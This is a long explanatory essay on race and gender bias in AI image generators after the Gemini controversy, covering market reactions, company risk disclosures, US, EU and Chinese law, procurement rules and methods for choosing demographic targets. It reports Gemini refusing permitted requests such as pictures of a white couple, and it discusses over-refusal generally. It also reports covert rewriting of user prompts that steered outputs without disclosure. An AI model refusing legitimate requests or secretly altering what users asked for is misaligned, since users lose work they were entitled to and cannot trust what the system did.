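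Investors' worries about Gemini are harder to identify. Its written answers, including the one about Elon Musk and Hitler, were causing a separate controversy in the same days. Nairametrics mentioned fears that doubts about Google's AI could weaken its position in search while Microsoft gained ground. An investor with no interest in race could have sold the shares because the pictures suggested that Google was bad at making AI products. The timing also complicates the idea that withdrawing a feature does a company little harm. Google had already switched the feature off when the shares fell, and the pause itself may have alarmed investors by showing that Google had no quick fix.

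Alphabet had a similar loss a year earlier for a reason unrelated to race or gender. *RealHarm* notes that the company lost about $100 billion in market value when a promotional video for Bard contained a factual error. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that investors react badly to any public failure of an important AI product.

A larger study, *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), supports the same conclusion. This event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies found that share prices fell on the whole. Accuracy failures did the most damage, followed by safety and privacy failures, and fairness failures did the least. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones.

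That ranking counts against the idea that the stock market makes companies fear bias most, since a company that cared only about its share price would worry more about wrong answers. But the categories overlap, and an image of a Black Founding Father could reasonably count as an accuracy failure. Share prices also reflect only part of a company's reputation. Executives may have personal reasons to dread being called racist, or may fear that it makes hiring harder, even if the share price barely moves.

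Some estimates of the damage are too uncertain to use. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found an average abnormal loss of 21% after AI incidents, but from only five US firms, so one firm that was already in trouble could account for much of the average.

### Pichai's memo

Sundar Pichai wrote to Google's staff on Tuesday 27 February, the day after the big fall. Albergotti published the full text. Pichai apologized and promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more thorough testing. He argued that people trust Google's products because the company has always tried to make them helpful, accurate and unbiased, and that its AI products had to meet the same standard.

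The memo doesn't mention the share price, but that proves little, since any chief executive would expect such a memo to leak and write it accordingly. The measures it promises are better evidence of motive than its tone. Someone who wanted only to end the bad publicity could have left images of people switched off for good, as Google did with the gorilla label. The memo instead promises better testing before launch, which costs more and also helps users.

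Albergotti, who put the pictures down to technical mistakes, thought Google could fix those more easily than the damage to its reputation.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies whose shares trade publicly in the US must describe the main risks to their business in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. They must include a risk if it is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A company can be held legally liable for a misleading filing, so its filings are a more reliable guide than its press releases to what it thinks could hurt it.

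In its annual report for 2025, Alphabet warned that problems with AI could lead to regulatory action, legal liability and "brand or reputational harm". It listed discrimination and harmful content among the possible causes, along with inaccuracy, defamation, infringement of intellectual property, privacy, cybersecurity and the protection of minors. In a separate passage about its brands, Alphabet warned that users might lose confidence if it failed to respond properly to objectionable content. The company therefore regards offensive output as a threat to its reputation, but its list does not present discrimination as a bigger threat than the other causes.

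Companies use risk factors to tell shareholders how they might lose money. Even a company deeply concerned about human rights would therefore write about effects on human rights and employment as Alphabet does, mainly as things that might lead to lawsuits and bad publicity.

Comparing filings with real events is more useful. Allmendinger and colleagues took 1,901 incidents where a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event, and checked whether the company had named that type of risk at either point. Representational harms, which in their study means discrimination or toxic content that affects groups, were missing from the filings for 85% of incidents before 2024 and only 3% since. Harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation or damage to the news media, were missing for 99% of incidents before 2024 and still for 96% since.

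This is close to what the incentive argument predicts. Offensive output, which is easy to attribute to one company, now appears in the filings, while harms that are spread across the public almost never do. But two other findings weaken the link between scandals and disclosure. Companies also became much better at disclosing ordinary system failures, such as wrong answers and malfunctions, so bias was not a special case. Individual scandals also rarely changed what a company disclosed. In 82 discrimination incidents, the company hadn't mentioned that type of risk beforehand, and it did so afterwards in only one of them.

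Disclosure of many kinds of risk rose at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT. New rules in the European Union and the United States arrived in the same period, and Allmendinger and colleagues could not separate their effects. The Gemini failure might have contributed, but the data can't show whether it did.

Most of the warnings about discrimination and privacy in company filings came from a few companies, particularly Meta and Microsoft, while Amazon and Apple rarely mentioned either risk. Microsoft had warned of the relevant type of risk before 60% of its system failures, but before none of its incidents involving harm to society. If fear of embarrassment affected every company in the same way, Apple's filings should look more like Microsoft's, though AI may matter less to Apple's business.

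Companies well beyond the AI industry worry that AI could damage their reputations. Vien (2025) reported in *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk had risen from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, and that reputational threats were their greatest concern. The causes they gave included bias, privacy, false answers and competition. Brian Campbell of The Conference Board, the business research group that did the count, said that one unsafe output or biased decision can spread rapidly and set off a reaction from customers, investors and regulators.

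The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, is evidence against a simple version of the argument that companies are protecting their reputations. Its risk section is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The section covers the reputation of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic also warned there that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company concerned only with short-term embarrassment would have left out human extinction, though a cynic can answer that the warning also makes the product sound powerful.

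Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing said little about the risks to everyone else, and proposed a second prospectus for the public. The second prospectus would address the problem Allmendinger and colleagues found, because it could include a risk even if that risk couldn't cost the company money.

### Protecting the brand or protecting people

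Some people who worry about the long-term dangers of AI suspect that companies manage appearances and neglect the dangers themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, made this kind of complaint about Anthropic in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He noted that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment failures, where AI doesn't act as its developers intend, as routine. He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission and still "sound as much as possible like a normal company".

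Mowshowitz was criticizing a financial document, but the same reasoning applies to image generators. A filter that stops offensive pictures makes a product look safe to anyone who tries it briefly. It doesn't affect whether the company can control a much more capable system, and it may make managers complacent if they treat a clean demonstration as proof of safety. On this argument, calling both filtering and control "safety" lets a company take credit for work on control while mostly working on filtering.

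The earlier evidence about image generators gives this criticism some support. When a model refuses harmless requests, or a company blocks a word, as Meta did with "slave", the company avoids a possible scandal but the user doesn't get the image. Stereotyped defaults also fit the criticism. No single picture reveals them, so a company guarding its reputation has less reason to fix them. Two years after Google was mocked for showing too much variety, Balestri's audit used prompts with very little detail and found that Google's and OpenAI's models still drew almost only people whom software labelled as white.

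Companies also seem to speak up mainly when they can't avoid it. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined responses collected in the AI Incident Database. Only five of the 64 reports were official statements that a developer or operator had made on its own initiative, and in all of those incidents, what had happened was hard to deny. The database relies on submissions, so it may be missing less publicized statements.

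In 2025, OpenAI admitted that its new image generator overrepresented men and white people. Protecting its reputation doesn't explain this so well, because very few users would have noticed and a company with only that motive could have kept quiet.

By contrast, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, thinks Anthropic has concentrated too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from the chatbots people already use. Khlaaf described its reputation for safety as a "veneer" that the company had used for marketing. Khlaaf and Mowshowitz agree that reputation influences what a company presents as safety work, but they disagree about which dangers the company neglects as a result. Determining who is closer to the truth would require comparing the actual safeguards.

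### The companies' reply

Google defended its tuning by pointing to its users around the world. Raghavan said the company wanted Gemini to "work well for everyone", and Krawczyk said in a post quoted by Morris that it wanted Gemini to "reflect our global user base".

Wanting a product to work for everyone is a commercial reason, but it is different from fear of scandal. If a shop owner in Lagos asks for a picture of a happy customer and gets a white man every time, the product works badly for that owner, even if nobody posts the result. A company that wants the owner's business should therefore care about defaults. If this were the whole explanation, though, Google should have been just as careful to obey users who stated a race. It is hard to claim that a product works for everyone when it refuses to draw a white couple. Raghavan accepted that this was a failure, so the aim may well have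 been sincere and the execution poor.

The two motives often support the same decision, because a user who gets an insulting picture may complain in public, and the product's fault then becomes bad publicity. They lead to different decisions mainly when outsiders can't see a fault, or when the safest choice for the brand is to remove something that people want.

### Why fairness researchers still want public pressure

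People who study bias can accept most of the incentive argument and still think that bad publicity does good, because a company that acts out of embarrassment helps the people it would otherwise have kept insulting. Alciné's post is a small example, since that public complaint got an insulting label removed within days.

Better evidence comes from systematic audits. Allmendinger and colleagues cite 2019 research by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, which found that after an independent audit publicly named companies whose AI products made more errors for some groups than for others, the companies narrowed those gaps. Allmendinger and colleagues also mention that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

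Audits like these put a different kind of pressure on companies than a viral screenshot does. An audit reports an error rate for each group, and the simplest honest way to lower a group's rate is to make the product work better for that group. A screenshot shows one error, which a company can keep from recurring by blocking a word, as Google did. Companies can also game an audit by tuning a model to the test, but the auditor can change the prompts the next year.

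## What the law asks of developers

A developer has a legal duty only when a court or regulator can make it do something, or make it pay for failing to. Alphabet listed legal liability alongside damage to its brand when it warned investors about its AI, but such a warning doesn't establish a legal duty, because a company can also fear a lawsuit it would win or the loss of a customer.

US developers have very few legal duties about the race and gender of the people in generated images. No federal statute requires a generator to show a particular mix of people or to depict the past correctly. Discrimination law mostly applies to how someone uses an image, and the federal order against "woke AI" sets conditions for selling to the government. The EU and China regulate generators more directly.

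### When a picture breaks discrimination law

US discrimination law bans acts such as refusing to hire someone, rent to them or lend to them because of race or sex. An image generator that produces twenty pictures of men when asked for "an engineer" does none of these. A woman who finds the pictures insulting has suffered a representational harm, and federal law gives her no general right to sue over it. Defamation law rarely helps, because it normally requires a false statement about an identifiable person, and a stereotype is about a group.

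The position changes when the picture goes into an advertisement for a home, a job or a loan:

- **Housing.** The Fair Housing Act bars anyone from making or publishing an advertisement that indicates a preference based on race, sex or several other traits.
- **Jobs.** Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 has a similar ban for employers, unions and employment agencies.
- **Credit.** Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars lenders from advertising in ways that would discourage a reasonable person from applying because of race or sex. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes that rule, has been moving to narrow it since November 2025.

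Housing has the clearest case law on pictures. In *Ragin v. New York Times* (1991), Black plaintiffs alleged that for 20 years the newspaper had carried property advertisements with thousands of models, almost none of them Black, and that the few Black models often appeared as doormen or maintenance workers. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed. Its test was whether an ordinary reader would think the advertisement suggested a racial preference, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove that the advertiser intended one.

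Another appeals court was stricter the same year, in a case against the *Cincinnati Enquirer*. It held that one advertisement with a few models, all white, was not enough by itself, and it refused to hold the newspaper responsible for a pattern across many advertisers.

A stereotyped default can produce such a pattern for a single advertiser. Suppose a letting agent generates ten advertisements with four people in each and never mentions race. In Balestri's audit of very bare prompts, 96.4% of the people looked white. If each of the agent's 40 people independently had that chance of looking white, the chance that all of them would is $0.964^{40}$, or about 23%. Real prompts would give different odds. The agent probably couldn't defend an all-white campaign by blaming the software, since intent isn't required.

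The developer faces less legal risk than the agent. Title VII's advertising ban doesn't cover a software company that is neither the employer nor the recruiter. The housing ban is wider, because it covers anyone who makes a discriminatory advertisement or causes someone else to make it, and a plaintiff could argue that this includes the developer of an advertising tool. The more immediate pressure is commercial, since advertisers have a legal reason to want a generator that varies the race and gender of the people it shows.

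None of these laws covers over-correction in a historical scene, though unequal refusals come closer to being covered. Federal law guarantees people of all races the same right to make contracts, and some states bar businesses from discriminating among customers. But those laws protect the customer, and as far as anyone has shown, Gemini refused requests for a "white couple" no matter who made them. A white couple who wanted a picture resembling themselves could argue that the refusal hurt them more than others. That argument is largely untested, so Ryan Carrier's suggestion that Gemini's tuning might be illegal is speculative.

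### Who answers for a generated picture

Even where an image is illegal, it is unclear whether the developer can be sued over it. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, but a service loses this protection for content it helped create.

When a user asks an image generator for "a nurse", the user provides the words and the model provides the face. The developer's contribution is more obvious when the prompt is rewritten. If a hidden instruction led to the words "South Asian man", they can hardly have come from the user. A developer can reply that its tool only carries out requests. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court argument in 2023 that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated content, but the Court has not ruled on the point. Losing that protection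 would not by itself make a developer liable, because the plaintiff would still have to show that the picture broke some other law.

How far the First Amendment protects AI-generated images is also unsettled. Fentonmiller (2026), in Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, cites the Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* that video games receive full First Amendment protection. If generated images receive the same protection, courts would probably strike down a law that dictated the racial mix in them, whichever mix it favoured.

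It isn't certain that AI outputs are protected as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, that a chatbot's output was speech. Protection would also have limits. According to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*, a federal judge let Minnesota keep its ban on "nudification" technology because of the state's interest in shielding the public from harm.

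### Executive Order 14319

The government has more freedom in choosing what to buy than in regulating speech. President Trump used that freedom on 23 July 2025 when he signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025).

The order's main examples involve images. According to the order, one major AI model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings because its training put DEI ahead of accuracy. Another allegedly refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, but made them for people of other races. The order names no company, but the historical examples match images that users posted from Gemini.

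The order describes those posts fairly, but its explanation goes further than the evidence, which points more to careless tuning than to a deliberate choice to sacrifice accuracy. The order also counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as DEI. Read literally, that includes rewriting the prompt "an auto mechanic" so that the images show mechanics of different races and genders, which changes no historical fact.

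The order requires federal agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs) built on two principles. *Truth-seeking* means answering factual questions truthfully, giving priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledging uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* means developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

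That exception lets vendors meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. The order also directs the government to avoid demanding model weights where it can. A developer that published an instruction to vary people's ancestry in open prompts would have a good argument that it had complied. Publishing the instruction would not excuse an image of a Founding Father as Asian, because the truth-seeking principle has no such exception.

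The order is enforced through federal contracts. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning the system. The order places no requirements on developers that don't sell to the government, and it states that the federal government should be hesitant to regulate AI in the private market. It also doesn't give members of the public a right to sue.

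The order's main rule covers LLMs, which it defines as models that generate "natural-language responses". Image generators produce pictures, so the order's most prominent examples fall outside that rule unless the picture comes from a product that also counts as an LLM. The order left the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, to suggest when agencies should apply the principles to other models.

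### What the budget office did about images

OMB's director issued the guidance on 11 December as memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Its only sentence on image tools, at the very end, states that agencies buying tools that generate images, voice or several kinds of media should use the guidance "where practicable" to decide which documents to request. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, called this flexibility notable, given the order's complaint about pictures.

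Under the memo, an agency buying a stand-alone image generator must at most consider asking for documentation. It does not have to check whether the tool can depict the constitutional convention accurately.

Many products, including ChatGPT, handle both text and images. The memo covers any LLM an agency buys, however the agency uses it, so an LLM that rewrites prompts in such a product seems to be covered even if the part that generates the images is not. It is less clear whether a picture can be an untruthful answer to a factual question. An illustration for a history leaflet might be one, but a recruitment poster probably couldn't be.

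For every LLM, agencies must request an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; user guides; and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask about system prompts, content filters, bias tests and any changes made to comply with another government's rules. Crowell & Moring noted that the memo bans no particular model and that many developers already publish some of this information. Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

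Agencies must name the requirements that are material to payment, which gives the documents more legal weight than they might seem to have. Crowell & Moring warned that a vendor that fails to meet these requirements could be suspended from federal contracting or held liable under the False Claims Act. Under that law, a company that knowingly makes false claims for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The conditions of sale therefore become legal duties, but only for vendors that chose to sign.

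### From the memo to actual contracts

The Department of Energy went further than OMB required. Its letter to contracting officers of 8 May 2026, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, includes a clause that applies the principles to "AI Systems" as well as LLMs. The clause could cover an image generator if the department decides that the OMB requirements should apply.

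The clause also makes vendors test for "ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias" and correct any material bias the government finds. If they don't, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract. Although the clause was written to carry out an order against DEI, it could push a vendor to show more variety, because a generator that drew nearly all scientists as white men might fail the demographic test.

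The letter applies only where AI is a predominant function of the purchase, and it mentions the Microsoft Office suite as a possible exemption. For now, it also excludes the contracts under which outside organizations run the department's national laboratories.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, instead narrowed its clause. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered AI systems in general. By June the clause covered only LLMs, and GSA had added a framework for the "Unbiased AI Principles", according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026).

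On 3 August four civil liberties and technology groups asked GSA to drop that framework. EPIC (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, summarized their case:

- The draft invoked historical accuracy and objectivity without saying how developers should achieve or measure them.
- GSA could judge compliance with its own benchmarks, so an administration could press vendors to change their models for political reasons.
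- A vendor that lost its contract this way could also have to pay the decommissioning costs.

The complaint about vagueness is weak for a picture of a US senator of 1850 and much stronger for one of a sailor in Nelson's navy. The worry about political pressure doesn't depend on how clear the history is. Companies also objected to the draft, and *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) names Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among those with major concerns.

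GSA gave way on much of this. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their LLMs answer factual questions accurately and objectively. GSA also capped a vendor's liability for decommissioning at 25% of the affected order, so a vendor that lost a $2 million order could owe up to $500,000 on top of the lost business.

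The government kept the right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend a model at any time. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, answered "Hallelujah" when asked about the removal of the principles. She thought the changes showed how unworkable the requirement had been.

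The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it covers chatbots, assistants and similar products where an LLM is a material feature and handles government data. It would cover Gemini and ChatGPT, but apparently not a simple image generator with no such feature.

The Pentagon followed on 20 October with a memo that calls compliance mandatory and gives its buyers contract templates they can adapt, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). As of early December 2026, the order is in force and agencies are writing it into contracts. OMB's memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, and GSA still has to take its clause through formal rulemaking. Federal buyers can demand documents and cancel contracts, but none of these measures sets rules for which people a developer's system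 depicts in images for the general public.

### State laws and the federal challenge to them

State laws on AI bias mostly cover decisions about people. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in areas such as hiring, housing and lending. The state replaced it with SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and covers disclosure and consumer rights in automated decisions. Elon Musk's xAI had sued over the older law in April, and Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended.

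An image generator doesn't decide who gets a job, so Colorado's rules would rarely apply to one. Illinois likewise regulates employers that use AI in hiring. Texas's broader law bars anyone from developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. It covers systems that generate content, but a stereotyped default is neither intentional nor, in most uses, unlawful. California's AI Transparency Act does apply to large image generators, but it concerns marking pictures as AI-made, not who appears in them.

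Federal officials are challenging the state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* pointed out that, contrary to the order's allegation, Colorado's original law did not expressly require companies to embed ideological bias.

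On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy on AI accuracy. If a company steers its AI toward a goal that users don't expect, the agency would regard that as probably deceptive. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* noted that this would hold even if the goal was to comply with anti-discrimination law. The proposal names Colorado's AI bias law as a source of pressure to steer AI this way, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*.

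The FTC's proposed policy matters more to image generators than Colorado's law does. Secretly adding "Asian" to a request for a mechanic looks like the kind of steering it targets, and unlike the procurement rules, it would affect products sold to the public. A company could avoid a charge of deceptive steering by disclosing the practice. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* says the disclosure would have to be repeated, clear and conspicuous, so a line in a system card would probably not be enough.

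The proposed statement drew immediate free-speech objections. EFF's Noble and Tsukayama argued in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026) that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Fentonmiller added that the FTC had not identified a single deceived consumer. The statement would also have little legal force. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of agency guidance, so it could hardly override a state law unless a court agreed. It still appears to be a proposal, so developers have reason to worry about it but do not yet have to follow it.

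### Europe and China

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules on bias to high-risk systems, whose providers must examine their training data for bias that could lead to discrimination. The high-risk list includes systems that place targeted job advertisements, screen applicants or assess creditworthiness, but not ordinary image generation. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027. They also widened developers' permission to process sensitive data, such as data on race, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

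Under the European Commission's guidelines, models that turn text into images or video can count as general-purpose AI models if developers trained them with more than about $10^{23}$ computing operations. Their providers must keep technical documentation, including methods for detecting identifiable biases where applicable. This requirement sets no target for who appears in the images.

The Act also requires providers to mark generated images in a machine-readable way. This applies equally to a picture of a Black Wehrmacht soldier and to a historically accurate one. The 2004 EU directive on equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services expressly excludes the content of media and advertising, though separate employment rules can still cover a discriminatory job advertisement.

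China's rules are the most direct. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. When they choose training data, design algorithms and run the service, providers must take effective measures against discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation and health. They must also take measures to make output more accurate and reliable.

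A technical standard that supports China's measures also limits over-refusal. It calls for a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should not refuse, on subjects including ethnicity, history and gender, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. Neither the EU nor the US government sets such a limit. Chinese law requires accuracy, but the measures also require content to uphold "core socialist values". Officials decide what that means, which puts political limits on what a model may depict.

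### One product in three markets

A hypothetical developer sells a design assistant to a US federal agency, to businesses in the EU and to the public in China. The assistant uses a chat model to rewrite the user's prompt and an image model to generate a picture from it.

| Request | US federal agency | EU business | Public in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a nurse" | May object to a hidden instruction to vary race | No required mix | Developer must act against discrimination by ethnicity and sex |
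| "a US senator from the 1800s" | Expects accuracy, if it applies the principles to images | No specific accuracy rule, but the image needs a mark | Developer must take measures to improve accuracy and label the image |
| "the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989" | May treat a refusal as political bias | No duty to draw it | Censorship rules effectively require a refusal |

The rules don't conflict over the senator, because a historically accurate image satisfies all of them. They do conflict to a limited extent over the nurse. Varying the nurses' race and gender would help show Chinese regulators that the developer is acting against discrimination, but it could count as manipulating racial representation under Trump's order. The developer can probably use the same approach in all three markets if it tells users about it.

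Disclosure can't resolve the conflict over Tiananmen Square, so the developer needs a separate version for China. That is easy if the restriction is in the system prompt or a filter, which the developer can remove for other customers. If the developer instead removed pictures of the protests from the training data, every version would have the same gap. The US agency could also ask about the removal, because OMB's memo lets buyers request a list of changes made to comply with another government's rules.

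## Which mix of people an underspecified prompt should produce

No law in the United States, the EU or China sets the exact mix of people a generator must show for a prompt like "a doctor", so each developer has to choose one.

People who complain about biased pictures often disagree about what an unbiased set would look like. In-Mind's *Blaming the biased bot?* notes that some writers call any departure from an even split of men and women "bias", while others use the word only for a significant departure from real-world shares. About 41% of US doctors are women, so 100 images of US doctors that include 41 women would be biased under the first definition but not the second.

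The main options for the mix are the real make-up of the occupation, equal shares for every group, the make-up of the population where the user lives, and a mix the user chooses.

### One hundred images of a doctor

Suppose a user in the United States generates 100 images of "a doctor". The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports the real make-up of the profession in *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. In 2025, women made up 25.9% of surgeons and 41.7% of "other physicians", a category about 13 times as large. The first row of the table below combines the two but leaves out emergency physicians and radiologists, much smaller groups for which the bureau gives no percentages.

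The table uses the US workforce to represent the local population, which is reasonable because doctors are adults of working age. The racial shares come from Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for nonagricultural workers in 2025, and the share of women comes from Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) figures for all workers in 2024. A user could choose any mix, so the last row is only an example, halfway between the real make-up and equal shares.

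| Target | Women | White | Asian | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real make-up of US doctors | 41 | 66 | 25 | 6 | 3 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Local population (US workers) | 47 | 75 | 8 | 13 | 4 |
| User's choice (example) | 45 | 46 | 25 | 15 | 14 |

Hispanic people can be of any race, so the table doesn't count them separately. They would make up about 6 of the 100 doctors under the first target and 20 under the third. The 2025 figures are averages of 11 months, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, because a government shutdown prevented the October survey.

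For doctors, the choice of target has little effect on gender but a large effect on race. Matching the local population instead of the profession's real make-up would cut the number of Asian doctors by about two thirds and double the number of Black doctors. In other occupations, the choice affects gender more. Women make up 97.3% of speech-language pathologists, so 100 images of one would include about three men if they matched the profession and 50 if they matched the local population.

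The result of equal shares also depends on how the developer defines the categories. OpenAI sorts the people in its test images into seven racial groups, three of which are Asian. If each group had an equal share, 100 doctors would include about 14 white doctors and 43 Asian ones.

The table doesn't show how race and gender combine, so a developer could match the first row with six Black doctors who were all men.

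Most people want one picture, and for a single picture a target can only be a probability, such as a 41% chance that the doctor is a woman. If a model always showed the most common kind of doctor, it would probably produce only white men, although about two in five US doctors are women. Even a developer who cares only about accuracy therefore needs some randomness in the results.

### The value judgement behind each target

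A developer who chooses the real demographic mix treats a picture as a description of the world, and thinks a generator shouldn't show the world as better than it is. *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (2025) gives this view some support, arguing that overrepresenting a group can also distort, through "diversity washing" that signals inclusion without reflecting real proportions.

Real proportions can be a poor target because they can result from unfair treatment. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) decided against using official shares from arrest records as a target for prompts such as "a person suspected of a crime", because arrests partly reflect how the police work. The same argument seems to apply at least to some extent to surgeons, because the make-up of the profession partly reflects who could get into medical school decades ago.

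The developer also has to decide which country's facts to use. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared images from five generators with German employment statistics and found that the models did not exaggerate gender imbalances overall. An earlier study using US statistics had found exaggeration. The two studies tested different models, and the German job categories only roughly matched the 151 occupations in the prompts, so the country isn't the only difference. Still, whether the same images exaggerate an imbalance could depend on which country's workforce they are compared with.

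Equal shares reflect the view that no group should look like the normal kind of doctor. Google's *Imagen 3* (2024) states a similar aim, for images to reflect that "anyone can be a doctor or a nurse". But that aim requires only that every group appear sometimes, so a set with six Black doctors in 100 arguably meets it. Equal shares require more, and could make viewers think a profession has opened up when it hasn't.

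Matching the user's local population assumes that people should see others like those around them. It would help with the tendency to treat the United States as the default country, since a user in Lagos who asked for pictures of doctors would get mostly Black doctors. But users in places with few minorities would rarely see any, and a travel agent in Oslo making a brochure about Kenya would get mostly white people.

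OpenAI wrote in March 2025 that its tests did not imply a single correct balance of race or gender, and that its choices might not match the population of any particular region. It hoped eventually to make the results of underspecified prompts more local to each user.

Adobe seems to have tried matching the people in images to the user's region already, with mixed results. In August 2025, a customer posting as itsf999 complained in *Alle Fotos mit Personen enthalten zumeist farbige Menschen* that most of the people in Firefly's pictures were people of colour, although the customer and nearly all their clients were white. An Adobe employee replied that Firefly uses a person's location to show ethnicities similar to those in the region, and suggested adding "Caucasian male" to the prompt. The customer answered that they were connecting from Europe, and that Firefly had rejected one prompt mentioning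 white skin. In *Bias in human images prompt* (2024), an Adobe employee logged in from Singapore had reported nearly the opposite problem, that Firefly defaulted to the local ethnicity and offered no way to choose a mixed group.

Letting users choose the mix of people puts their purposes ahead of any general idea of fairness. A clinic can match its posters to its patients, and a novelist can get images that fit the characters. But users can also leave a group out, and the developer has to decide whether to allow that.

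### Making the target a setting

Nizam and Davis built a system that asks the user for a target mix of people before it makes images. The user can pick equal shares, the real make-up of an occupation in one country or worldwide, or custom figures. If the target depends on statistics, GPT-4o supplies the groups, their shares, its sources and a confidence score. The system then writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian", and runs it in proportion to that group's share, so a 25% share of 100 images means 25 runs.

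For prompts with no reliable statistics, such as "a smiling person", the system aims for equal shares of six skin types. These come from the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use. Software then measures skin tone in the finished images, and the researchers calculate

$$\text{error} = (p_1-q_1)^2 + (p_2-q_2)^2 + \cdots + (p_K-q_K)^2$$

where each $q$ is a group's target share and each $p$ is its actual share. They sorted the images into light, medium and dark skin. With a target of one third each, the error is 0 for a perfect match and 0.67 if every image lands in the same group.

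Nizam and Davis tested 30 occupations and six other prompts. The average error for the occupations fell from 0.129 to 0.030 with a version of Stable Diffusion and a target of equal shares. Among people in high-status jobs, the share with one light skin type fell from 69% to 27%, and the share with either of the two darkest types rose from less than 2% to 30%. The error also fell on three other generators, although some of the percentage improvements listed for DALL·E 2 don't match the error figures beside them.

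Two rival methods made the same version of Stable Diffusion less balanced than it was without them, with average errors of 0.378 and 0.335. Both produced mostly dark-skinned people. Nizam and Davis think this happened because captions in the training data often mention dark skin but rarely light skin, so words for dark skin have a much stronger effect. This fits Seshadri and colleagues' finding that captions tend to mention what is unusual. An instruction to show more variety can therefore overcorrect badly if nobody counts the results.

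The accuracy of the system's targets depends on the statistics behind them. In Nizam and Davis's example for "doctor", GPT-4o returned 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. In the official US figures, only about 3% of doctors are in the "other" group. A different source or region could explain the gap, and users can check this because the system records its sources.

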